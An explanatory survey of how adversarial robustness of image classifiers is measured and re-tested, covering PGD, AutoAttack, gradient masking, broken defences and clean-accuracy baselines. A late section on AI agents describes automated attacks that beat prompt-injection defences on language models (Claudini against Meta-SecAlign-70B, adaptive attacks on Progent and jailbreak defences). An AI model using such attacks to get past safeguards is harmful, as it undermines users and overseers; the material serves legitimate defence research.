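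But the loss of a real network curves, so the slope at the original image may not predict the loss well a distance ε away. Because of this, training on one-step attacks, which takes little compute, can produce networks that resist those attacks but not stronger ones, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one training method produced networks with 80.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% accuracy under a stronger set of attacks at ε = 12/255. The failure can also depend on chance. The basic training method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) avoided it in only half of its runs.

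### Many steps, several starts

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size, α, and measures the gradient afresh each time. If δ is the perturbation so far, the update is

δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(gradient))

where "clip" pulls any colour value that has strayed outside the budget or the valid range back to the nearest permitted value. PGD starts from a random point within the budget. The same procedure starting from the original image is called I-FGSM or BIM.

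The tester has to choose the step size, the number of steps and the number of starts, and a poor choice makes the network look more robust than it is. Yu and colleagues used a budget of 2/255 and ten steps of 0.5/255. Those steps can move a colour value by up to 5/255, enough to cross the permitted range of 4/255. Ten steps of 0.1/255 could not have reached the edge of that range from its centre. Very large steps are also a problem because they make the attack jump back and forth between the edges.

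The number after "PGD" is the number of steps, so PGD-20 takes 20. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) runs PGD with 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, which is useful because accuracy that still falls between 50 and 100 steps shows that the attack hasn't converged. The same experiments use five random restarts, because a search that always moves to increase the loss can get stuck at a poor local maximum. An image counts as broken if the attack succeeds from any of the five starts.

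The choice of loss also matters. When a network gives the true label a probability close to 1, the cross-entropy gradient is close to zero, and rounding can make it exactly zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, even if a small perturbation would cause an error. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) instead uses the gap between the score of the true label and the highest score of any wrong label, which keeps the gradient usable.

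### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, took these choices away from the tester. Their ensemble, AutoAttack, has four parts:

- APGD with cross-entropy, a version of PGD that starts with large steps and shortens them when the loss stops rising.
- APGD with a different loss, which in its simplest form is −(z_true − z_wrong) ÷ (z₁ − z₃). Here z_true is the score of the true label, z_wrong is the best score of any wrong label, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 makes a network look far more certain but leaves this ratio unchanged.
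- FAB, which looks for the nearest point where the network's answer changes.
- Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It needs no gradient, so it still works when a defence makes the gradient useless.

AutoAttack often gives a much lower accuracy than PGD alone. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, one method's accuracy at 8/255 is 51.3% under PGD-50 and 42.4% under AutoAttack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, however, FAB and Square Attack fooled the model on no images that APGD had missed. This is reassuring because Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it would probably have succeeded on some of those images if the gradients had been misleading.

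A network that makes random choices as it runs needs a different version of AutoAttack, because its gradient changes from one run to the next. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* averages the gradient over 20 runs at each attack step, and warns that the resulting scores don't match those from standard AutoAttack. Any fixed set of attacks can also miss a weakness that an adaptive attack would find.

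### Combining attacks one image at a time

Suppose a classifier labels every clean image correctly and two attacks each fool it on 40% of the images. Its average accuracy under the two attacks is 60%. Its robust accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly under both attacks, is also 60% if the attacks fool it on the same images, but 20% if they fool it on entirely different ones.

An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, so the tester must combine results image by image. Averaging the accuracies from separate attacks is misleading, because adding a weak attack raises the average. Taking the lowest of the separate accuracies is better, but it doesn't distinguish the two cases in the example, because it gives 60% in both.

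*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate score for each attack and an image-by-image worst case. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a small network, ResNet-18, trained on attacked images with and without one of two add-on modules. CAS is an older module that suppresses some of the network's internal signals, and A3 is the paper's own. The row of averages is calculated from the four attacks above it.

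| | No module | CAS | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 85.04% | 82.45% | 84.37% |
| FGSM | 56.96% | 56.81% | 62.43% |
| PGD-20 | 49.12% | 50.02% | 58.66% |
| PGD-100 | 47.51% | 48.93% | 57.01% |
| C&W | 48.19% | 50.20% | 52.33% |
| Average of the four attacks | 50.4% | 51.5% | 57.6% |
| Worst case, image by image | 46.05% | 46.97% | 51.04% |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% | 43.40% | 47.28% |

Without a module, the network correctly classified 4,751 of the 10,000 images under PGD-100, but it misclassified 146 of those under at least one of the other simpler attacks. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by almost two more points. CAS appears to help under PGD-100 and in the worst case over the four simpler attacks, but it slightly lowers accuracy under AutoAttack. A3 helps under every attack, but testing with PGD-100 alone would overstate its benefit about threefold, since it gains 9.5 points under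 PGD-100 and 3.0 under AutoAttack.

### Minimum perturbations and accuracy curves

A score at 8/255 doesn't tell a reader how the network does at 4/255 or 12/255. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, describe two ways to set up the search:

fixed budget: maximise the loss, subject to size of perturbation ≤ ε

minimum perturbation: minimise the size of the perturbation, subject to a wrong answer

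The second search gives each image a distance, which is zero if the network was wrong from the start. Robust accuracy at any ε is the share of images whose distance is greater than ε, so one run gives the whole curve of accuracy against ε. For example, if five images have distances of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14 (in units of 1/255), accuracy is 80% at ε = 1/255, 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 10/255. Dong and colleagues get the same curve with a fixed-budget attack by searching for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds on each image. Neither search is exact in practice, so the measured distances are usually too large and the curve too high.

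Some papers report only the median distance, which is 5/255 in this example. That number can't be compared with another paper's accuracy at 8/255, because the two describe different points on the curve of accuracy against perturbation size.

The accuracy curves of two models can cross as the perturbation budget grows. Suppose model E has 95% clean accuracy and loses 6 points for each 1/255 of budget, while model F has 80% and loses 3. At 2/255, E leads by 83% to 74%. The curves meet at 5/255, where both models score 65%, and at 8/255 F leads by 56% to 47%. E labels more clean images correctly, but more of them lie close to its decision boundary. Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks on 16 models and found that the ranking of defences could change with both the budget and the number of attack steps, so they plotted accuracy against each. A defence whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 steps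 takes more computation to break than one whose accuracy falls to zero after 10, though both have a robust accuracy of zero.

The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, but that number depends on the model's clean accuracy, where the curve starts. Between 0 and 8/255, E averages 71% and F averages 68%, so E has the larger area even though F is more accurate at 8/255. Dividing by clean accuracy reverses the order again, to 75% for E and 85% for F. Cinà and colleagues therefore warn against comparing areas across models with different clean accuracies, and use them to compare attacks on the same model. Their benchmark, AttackBench, plots the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each budget and scores each attack by how close its own curve comes to that line, with 1 as a perfect score. Of the 102 attacks they tested on nine networks, APGD was among the few that consistently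 did well, at least in a sound implementation.

Accuracy at large perturbation budgets can reveal a failing attack. With an L∞ budget of 0.5 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, and the network must give them all the same label. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so robust accuracy at this budget can't exceed 10%. If the measured accuracy is higher, the attack is failing.

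Some tables of accuracy against ε report results for several networks rather than one. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, one method's clean accuracy is 87.9% in the row for 4/255 and 74.6% in the row for 16/255. A single network has one clean accuracy, so these must be separate networks, each trained for its own ε.

### The strongest current scores

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it. It ranks networks by the second figure. On CIFAR-10, for L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, the best network has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. It is a very large WideResNet, a common type of image network, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images.

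The second-placed entry, MeanSparse, shows why the leaderboard needs both columns. It is the winning network with one operation added, and it scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. An attack that used an approximate gradient for the added operation lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, below the score of the network it was meant to improve. *VanillaBench* gives 75.28% as the highest robust accuracy in this category, but one of its chart captions puts the top of the range at 64%.

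Robustness has improved greatly since the early years. The leaderboard's entry for a well-known 2018 paper, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, scores only 44.04%. But the best network still fails on more than a quarter of the images under perturbations that barely change their appearance.

*VanillaBench* notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. Papers since then have mostly tested new training methods on smaller networks, so their scores are lower. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) reports 56.49% with a mid-sized WideResNet.

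| Test | Model | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | First on RobustBench, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Second on RobustBench, with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% (73.10% at worst) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Sournac and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | 87.37% | 56.49% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Gonçalves and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | 86.64% | 51.62% |
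| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, ResNet-18 | – | 50.45% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Top entry in *VanillaBench*, Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The 2026 results are useful for comparison with other methods that the same researchers ran on the same network. They aren't records even for a network of that size, since RobustBench lists a WideResNet-34-10 from 2022 at 58.04% with no extra training data.

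The ImageNet figure of 62.12% calls for some caution because it comes from AutoAttack alone and the model uses MeanSparse. The approximate-gradient attack lowered a MeanSparse model's accuracy by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10, and RobustBench records a fall from 44.78% to 42.25% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Researchers have also published a higher ImageNet figure. A much larger network, trained on a web-scale collection of images, beat an earlier record by 11.4 points, which puts it at about 71%.

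ImageNet scores also tend to be based on fewer images. *EasyRobust* (2025) measures clean accuracy on 50,000 images and robust accuracy on 5,000. Its weakest network, VGG13, scores 49.14% and 23.08%, an apparent drop of 26 points, but its clean accuracy on those 5,000 images could easily be a point above or below 49.14%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses the same 1,000 images for clean accuracy, PGD-100 and AutoAttack, which avoids the mismatch but widens the margin of error.

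### Models that may decline to answer

Some systems may abstain instead of classifying an image, for example by passing a doubtful one to a person. Suppose such a model is tested on 1,000 attacked images and classifies 540 correctly and 60 incorrectly, abstaining on the other 400. Its accuracy is 54% if abstentions count as errors and 90% if they are left out. The attacker fails to get a wrong answer accepted on 94% of the images. A paper could report any of these three figures as accuracy under attack.

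Researchers who study abstention, or selective classification, therefore report two numbers:

coverage = inputs answered ÷ all inputs

selective risk = wrong answers ÷ inputs answered

In the example, coverage is 60% and selective risk is 10%. Risk alone is not a useful measure, because a model can avoid all mistakes by never answering.

The model abstains when an uncertainty score exceeds a threshold, and moving the threshold trades coverage against risk. Sournac and colleagues summarise this trade-off with AUGRC, which is the share of all inputs that the model answers wrongly (6% in the example), averaged over every level of coverage. A lower AUGRC is better.

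Robust accuracy and AUGRC can rank training methods differently. In one setting, TRADES had 52.92% accuracy under AutoAttack and standard adversarial training had 51.63%, but TRADES had the worse AUGRC, 12.82 against 12.32. If a model's confidence scores ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, its AUGRC would be half the square of its error rate, which is 11.1 for TRADES and 11.7 for standard adversarial training. TRADES is further above its ideal value because its scores more often rank wrong answers above correct ones.

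Imperfect uncertainty scores can greatly reduce the share of attacked images a model can answer at an acceptable risk. With another training recipe, a method called IKL-AT labelled 55.4% of attacked images correctly. With perfect uncertainty scores, it could have answered at least that share without error. Sournac and colleagues found that with its actual scores it could answer only 23% if the risk was to stay within 5%. The two other established methods in that comparison could answer 26% and 18%. These figures may still overstate the models' robustness, because AutoAttack tries only to cause a wrong answer. An attacker who also aimed for a low uncertainty score might get more errors past the threshold. Coverage under attack is the relevant measure for an attacker who instead wants to flood the human reviewers with abstentions.

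### Detection and segmentation

An object detector draws labelled boxes around the things in a picture, so it can be partly right about one image. The usual measure is mean average precision (mAP). A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough. Precision is the share of drawn boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Average precision combines the two over all confidence thresholds, and mAP is its mean over the classes. The tester compares mAP before and after the attack. HEART also recommends separate measures for objects that the detector hallucinates, mislabels or no longer finds, since these failures have different consequences.

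Segmentation gives a label to every pixel. Yu and colleagues studied a demanding version in which a model compares two satellite images of the same place and reports which pixels changed and what the land cover was before and after. Ordinary accuracy says little here, because most land doesn't change. If 95% of pixels are unchanged, a map that shows no change anywhere is 95% accurate. They use the F-score instead:

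F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A map that marks no changes has an F-score of zero because it includes none of the real ones. Yu and colleagues' "attack success rate" is the percentage by which an attack lowers the F-score. It isn't a share of images or pixels, so it can't be compared directly with a classifier's attack success rate.

Yu and colleagues attacked six models on four datasets with PGD at a budget of 2/255, changing both images. When the attack was aimed at the full output, which needs both the right location and the right land cover, the F-score for that output fell by 85% to 90%, while the F-score for location alone fell by only 23% to 32%. The smaller drop doesn't show that the location output is robust, because its F-score fell by 70% to 86% when the attack was aimed at location. For one model, FoBa, the attack on location reduced the full-output F-score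 more (87.5%) than the attack designed for the full output did (85.2%). A worst-case test of these models therefore has to cover several attack goals as well as several search methods.

Each of these percentages is the mean of the falls in F-score on the four datasets, which differs from the fall in the mean F-score. For a model called HRSCD4, the mean fall is 85.36%, while the mean F-score falls by 82.5%.

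To show what goes wrong, Yu and colleagues also count three kinds of pixel error, each with its own denominator:

hidden changes = changes that the attack hides ÷ real changes detected before the attack

false changes = unchanged pixels marked as changed under attack ÷ all unchanged pixels

mislabelled changes = changes with the wrong land cover ÷ real changes still detected under attack

The rate of false changes includes false alarms that the model raised before the attack, just as robust error includes mistakes on clean inputs. The rate of hidden changes excludes changes that the model had already missed. A model that detects few changes before the attack can therefore have a low rate of hidden changes, much as a poor classifier can have a small accuracy drop.

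## Repeat tests of published robustness figures

A better attack can lower a published robust accuracy. The lower figure is easy to check, because each successful adversarial image is a counterexample. A reader can measure its perturbation and run the network on it to confirm the error. If the perturbations are within the budget and the network is the one in the first paper, the first figure was too high. The new figure is also only an upper bound, so a third test may lower it again.

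### DEEPSEC and its critique

DEEPSEC is a software platform for testing many attacks and defences under the same conditions. Ling and colleagues presented it at IEEE S&P in 2019 and concluded that all the defences they tested were "more or less" effective. Carlini (2019) replied in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* that most of those defences had 0% robust accuracy against the best attacks then known.

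DEEPSEC computed its perturbations against an undefended network and replayed them on the defended ones, so no attack took account of the defence. *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*, a GitHub post by Carlini (2019), compared this to testing a new computer that stores its bytes in an unusual order. Existing malware would fail on it, but the computer would be no more secure, because an attacker could rewrite the malware.

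Replaying also distorted the comparison between attacks. The LLC attack takes one step towards the label the network finds least likely, and ILLC repeats that step. DEEPSEC replayed only the images that had fooled the undefended network, which were 134 of 1,000 for LLC and all 1,000 for ILLC. Against a network trained on attacked images, it reports a success rate of 39% for LLC and only 16.3% for ILLC, but LLC succeeded on about 52 images and ILLC on 163. Over the same 1,000 images, LLC's rate would be 5.2%, or somewhat more if any of the 866 omitted images would also have fooled the defended network.

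DEEPSEC then ranked defences by their average result over all attacks, including attacks with different norms. Carlini worked out that a score of 60% would mean an attacker fails 60% of the time when choosing attacks at random with fixed odds. The attacker would choose an L∞ attack 50% of the time, an L2 attack 45% and an L0 attack (which limits how many values may change) 5%, then pick one attack of that kind at random, which no real attacker does.

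On CIFAR-10, a simple form of adversarial training called NAT had a better average than the PGD-based version, although it had proved less robust under direct attack. DEEPSEC's copy of the PGD-based version was also weaker than the original. It used a smaller network, trained for 20 passes through the data instead of 83, and mixed clean images into the training.

The attacks were weak too. The table gives success rates on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

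| Attack | Success rate in DEEPSEC | Success rate elsewhere | Source of the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's own version, same network |
| JSMA, which changes a limited number of pixels | 76% | 95% | CleverHans, a public attack library, same network |
| BIM | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier paper |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier paper |

The first two rows are the better evidence because only the attack code changed. For the last two rows, the earlier paper used different networks, which could explain part of the gap.

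DEEPSEC gives no error bars. When Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The 66% is almost five standard deviations above that average, so chance can't explain the discrepancy. But with that much variation, two success rates from single runs would have to differ by about 19 points to be significantly different at the 5% level. Many of the differences DEEPSEC reports between attacks may therefore be only random variation.

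DEEPSEC's maintainer replied on GitHub that the paper had stated its scope at the start of its second section, where it describes an attacker who knows the network but not the defence. The maintainer added that an adaptive attack depends on the attacker's skill, that nobody can prove a particular one is the best, and that users could run DEEPSEC's attacks directly on most of the defended networks by swapping a file. The point about proof is correct and applies to every accuracy measured by attack. Some of these figures are still better than others, because the valid attack that breaks more images gives the tighter bound.

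Carlini answered that the abstract and conclusions should also state the restriction on scope, because a conference speaker had already cited the paper as evidence that existing defences withstand white-box attacks. With that restriction, some of DEEPSEC's results are a useful measure of how well a defence resists perturbations made for a different network.

### How a defence can hide its gradients

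An attack aimed directly at a defence can also fail even though the network is still easy to fool. This usually happens because of gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients, where the gradient no longer points towards the wrong answers.

Suppose a network classifies an image as "dog" if one colour value is 100 or more, and as "truck" otherwise. An attacker who can change the value by at most 8 can get a truck image with a value of 97 classified as "dog" by raising the value to 105. A defence that rounds every value down to a multiple of 10 doesn't prevent this, because 105 becomes 100, which is still classified as "dog". However, an attack that follows the gradient from 97 never changes the value, because 97 and nearby values such as 97.1 all round down to 90, which makes the gradient zero. The attack then wrongly reports the image as safe. An attacker who ignores the rounding when computing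 the gradient, and applies it only when checking the answer, finds the successful change immediately.

Randomness inside the network and very confident outputs can have a similar effect. Masking can also occur unintentionally with ordinary training methods. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a finding that TRADES produces it under certain settings.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the threat models that the original papers had set. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Carlini and Wagner had evaded ten methods for detecting attacked images in 2017, and that in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they tested,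 which dated from 2018 to 2020. Adversarial training, which teaches the network on attacked images, has held up under adaptive attacks.

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran a broader re-test that used the same automatic procedure, AutoAttack, on every model. According to *Auto-ART*, they tested more than 50 defended models and often found robust accuracies more than 10 percentage points below the published ones.

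By 2025, repeat tests had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. This count doesn't show what share of all published figures are wrong, because researchers can choose to retest defences that look weak, and a paper that confirms an old figure is harder to publish.

### Signs that an attack has failed

Some errors are visible in the published results themselves. Every perturbation allowed at a budget of 0.2 is also allowed at 0.6, so the best attack at 0.6 must succeed at least as often as the best attack at 0.2. But Carlini pointed out that DEEPSEC reports an MNIST attack that succeeded less often at 0.6 than at 0.2. At 0.6, the attack must have missed perturbations that would have worked. This can happen when an attack always moves the full distance and overshoots the region where the network is wrong.

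The same reasoning gives two other checks. An attack that uses the network's gradients should do at least as well as one that only queries the network, and an attack that keeps its best result should not get weaker when a step is repeated. If either check fails, the tester should suspect an error in the attack or the arithmetic, as with DEEPSEC's figures for LLC and ILLC.

The robust accuracy first published for Sabre, a defence accepted at IEEE S&P 2024, was wrong because of a bug in the evaluation code. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) argues that the Sabre paper's own figures contained all the evidence needed to see that the evaluation had gone wrong, and that some of the paper's claims were mathematically impossible. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) reports that correcting one line of code lowered Sabre's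 robust accuracy to 0%. A revised version of Sabre added a new component but had a second bug, and changing one more line reduced its robust accuracy to below baseline levels.

A comparison with earlier attacks can also show that an attack was too weak. *Keep It Real* (2025) tried a new attack on a purification defence, which tries to remove the perturbation from an image before classifying it. Accuracy under the attack was 69%, but an older attack had already brought it down to 42.15% with a smaller budget, so the 69% reflected the new attack's weakness. A second attack, which computed the gradient through the entire defence, left an average accuracy of 28.1% on images that the model had classified correctly beforehand. Multiplying by the clean accuracy of 70.7% gives an accuracy of 19.9% on all images.

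The defence in that test is random, so its accuracy varied between attack steps, with a minimum of 21.9%. *Keep It Real* reports both this minimum and the average over steps 50 to 100. The average is the fairer summary, because the lowest of many noisy measurements depends partly on luck.

### The same attack in different libraries

Many researchers take their attacks from public libraries, and the choice of library can affect the result more than the choice of attack. AttackBench, the benchmark that Cinà and colleagues summarised in 2025, tests this by comparing 102 implementations of 20 attacks. To keep the comparison fair, it counts every time an attack runs the network or computes a gradient, and stops the attack at a fixed limit (full paper: Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024, *AttackBench*). Without this limit, an attack with five restarts could do five times as much work as an attack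 with one. The benchmark also keeps the best perturbation that each attack finds, whereas many libraries return the last one.

The optimality score compares each attack's accuracy curve with that of all the attacks combined, which uses the smallest successful perturbation that any of them found for each image. If ε₀ is the budget at which the combination brings accuracy to zero, and both areas under the curves run from 0 to ε₀, then:

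optimality = (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area for this attack) ÷ (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area for the combination)

An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0. The benchmark averages the scores over several networks.

On CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues found that APGD scored 90.9% in a library called AdvLib and 26% in ART, a widely used toolbox from IBM. The score is the average accuracy drop an attack causes over a range of budgets, as a percentage of the drop caused by a combination of attacks. Suppose a network has a clean accuracy of 90% and the combination lowers its average accuracy to 40%. If these scores applied to that network, a tester using AdvLib's version would measure an average accuracy of about 45% and a tester using ART's would measure 77%, though both would report using APGD.

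Cinà and colleagues say that such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. They also found five programming errors in the attack code. For others to be able to repeat a test, a paper therefore has to give the library, its version and the settings as well as the name of the attack.

A score of 1 means only that no other attack in the benchmark did better. Adding a stronger attack improves the combination and can lower the older scores.

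### Repeat tests that needed correcting

A repeat test can contain errors of its own. The defence Ensemble Everything Everywhere combines predictions from many layers of one network, which sees each image at several resolutions. It seemed more credible than most because its accuracy under AutoAttack was high but plausible, and because attacks on it produced recognisable shapes, which suggested that its gradients were informative. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) nevertheless found gradient masking and concluded that the defence was less robust than its inventors had claimed.

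The first version of that re-test reported a robust accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack had exceeded its perturbation limit of 8/255. It ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round added up to 8/255 to the previous round's output instead of limiting the total change from the original image. The total reached about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and could go as high as 160/255. Comparing each final image with its original would have revealed the mistake. Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, who co-wrote the re-test, acknowledged it.

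Fort, who co-invented the defence, ran an attack that stayed within 8/255 and measured a robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. That figure is preliminary, and it comes from a much stronger version of the network than the demonstration model in the re-test. Because both the network and the attack budget changed, these figures cannot show how much of the difference between near zero and 20% the budget error caused.

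AutoAttack has exposed many inflated robustness figures, but it can also produce them. DiffPure is a purification defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. The original evaluation, which used AutoAttack with estimated gradients, gave DiffPure 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) recounts a later evaluation that found 45.83%, almost 25 points lower.

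*AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion-based defences because it couldn't make proper use of their gradients. Its own tests use exact gradients, with 200 PGD steps and an average over 20 random runs at each step. This requires 4,000 gradient computations per image, each through the whole chain of denoising steps. The amount of computation helps to explain why earlier tests relied on approximations. In *Keep It Real*, the successful attack on a purification defence took two days on two high-end graphics cards.

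### AI agents that test defences

Adaptive attacks take expert time, so most defences never face one from an independent researcher. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could carry out such attacks. They searched about 612,000 papers and found 211 that proposed suitably varied defences and had public code. After a few hours of work on each, they could get only 46 to run. They attribute the failures mainly to outdated software and missing instructions, and don't suggest that the other papers were wrong. An outsider would therefore struggle even to repeat the original test for most of these defences.

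The 46 papers yielded 51 working implementations. For each, an AI agent received the code, 1,000 images and a budget, and had to return 1,000 perturbed images. The best agent in the first version of the study used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences. Average accuracy was 85.8% on the unaltered images and 63.5% under the agent's attacks.

Most of the failures had little to do with robustness. The agent got only 31 of the defences to run in a usable form and could compute gradients for 22 of those. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version lacks. An agent like this may therefore fail to break a defence simply because the code is hard to work with.

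The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and several agents together broke 37%. The combined agents broke 87% of 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. These agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates are a poor guide to what current models can do.

In this benchmark, a defence is "broken" if its robust accuracy is less than half its clean accuracy. A defence with 90% clean accuracy and a correctly published robust accuracy of 44% would count as broken even if the agent only confirmed the published figure. Carlini and colleagues also warn that they may have used poor settings or simplified versions of some defences, so a success in the benchmark doesn't refute the original paper. To refute it, someone would have to run the attack on the original model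 and compare the result with the published figure.

Researchers have since used AI agents to improve the attacks themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), an agent repeatedly modified existing attack algorithms for language models, using measured results to improve them. One target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The agent's attacks succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 56% for the best existing method, according to the abstract published by MATS, a research training programme. The agent had developed these attacks on other models, without tuning them to this one. A tester who used only existing methods would have underestimated the attack success rate by 44 points.

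Much of the gain came from combining and tuning known methods, which suggests that many published attacks were far from full strength. *Claudini* argues that new defences should at least survive this kind of automated attack. That is a reasonable standard for attacks that give the agent a numerical score to improve, though a better agent or a person could still break a defence that passes. Human researchers have found similar weaknesses. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used stronger adaptive attacks to bypass defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to provide harmful information.

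Some repeat tests agree with the original, at least in direction. Progent is a defence that checks an AI agent's actions against a set of rules, which a language model can update. Its developers attacked the updating step, using GPT-4o as the agent, and reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) repeated the test with a weaker agent, and attack success again fell when Progent was on. A weak agent may obey the hidden instruction but be unable to carry it out, so its attack success rate can be low even without a defence. The test therefore includes an undefended agent on the same tasks.

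## Comparisons of clean accuracy across many robust models

A robust accuracy that holds up in repeat tests still doesn't tell a user how much clean accuracy the defence cost. Most papers give the robust model's clean accuracy but no ordinary model to compare it with. In July 2026, Niklas Bunzel's *VanillaBench* supplied this comparison for 186 robust models from RobustBench, using the formula

gap = clean accuracy of the robust model − clean accuracy of an ordinary model

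A negative gap means that the defence lowered clean accuracy, so the loss is the gap with its sign reversed. Its size depends heavily on which ordinary model is used as the baseline. *VanillaBench* takes some baselines from Papers with Code, a set of public leaderboards, and others from ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the average loss in percentage points.

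| Track | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Cost against best ordinary model | Cost against median ordinary model | Cost against same or similar architecture | Cost against same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
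| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

The best ordinary model is the right baseline for someone choosing between deploying it and deploying a robust model. Measuring the effect of robust training itself requires an ordinary model with the same architecture as the robust one. On ImageNet, switching from the first baseline to the second halves the measured drop in clean accuracy.

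Two other baselines add little. The first is the best ordinary model published by the same year as the robust one. This is nearly always the best ordinary model overall, because the leaders date from 2022 or earlier. The second baseline excludes ordinary models trained on extra data, but the best score on every track is the same with or without this filter. On ImageNet, that score is CoCa's 91.0%. CoCa was trained on a huge collection of captioned images, so the filter missed at least one model.

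The chart captions in *VanillaBench* understate the top robust accuracy and also misstate the range of clean accuracy. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they give a clean accuracy range of 82–94%, but the models listed on RobustBench range from 44.73% to 95.23%.

### Errors in the architecture matches

Of the 184 robust models with an architecture baseline, 94 use a substitute network's accuracy as the baseline, because nobody had published the accuracy of the exact network under ordinary training. The substitute for WideResNet-70-16, a common choice among the most robust models, is the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which scores 95.34% on CIFAR-10.

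*VanillaBench* appears to use the same 95.34% baseline on CIFAR-100. It lists the top model there, with 75.13% clean accuracy, as 20.21 points below its baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. The largest drop on the track, 34.48 points, is also exactly the difference between 95.34% and the 60.86% that RobustBench gives for another WideResNet-70-16. That baseline can't be right, because the best CIFAR-100 error rate in *Wide Residual Networks* (2016), which introduced this family of models, is 18.3%, an accuracy of only 81.7%.

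WideResNet-28-10, which reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, would be a better substitute baseline. The top model's accuracy drop would then be 5.6 points instead of 20.2. If all nine entries built on WideResNet-70-16 have the wrong baseline, correcting them lowers the track's average drop from 17.5 points to about 14.0, in line with the entries that have an exactly matching baseline.

On CIFAR-10, the same substitute probably makes the accuracy drop look too small. WideResNet-28-10 scores 96.0%, and the larger WideResNet-70-16 should do at least as well. With the substitute, the most robust L2 model, at 95.51%, seems to beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.17 points, but none of the nine exact matches on that track shows a gain.

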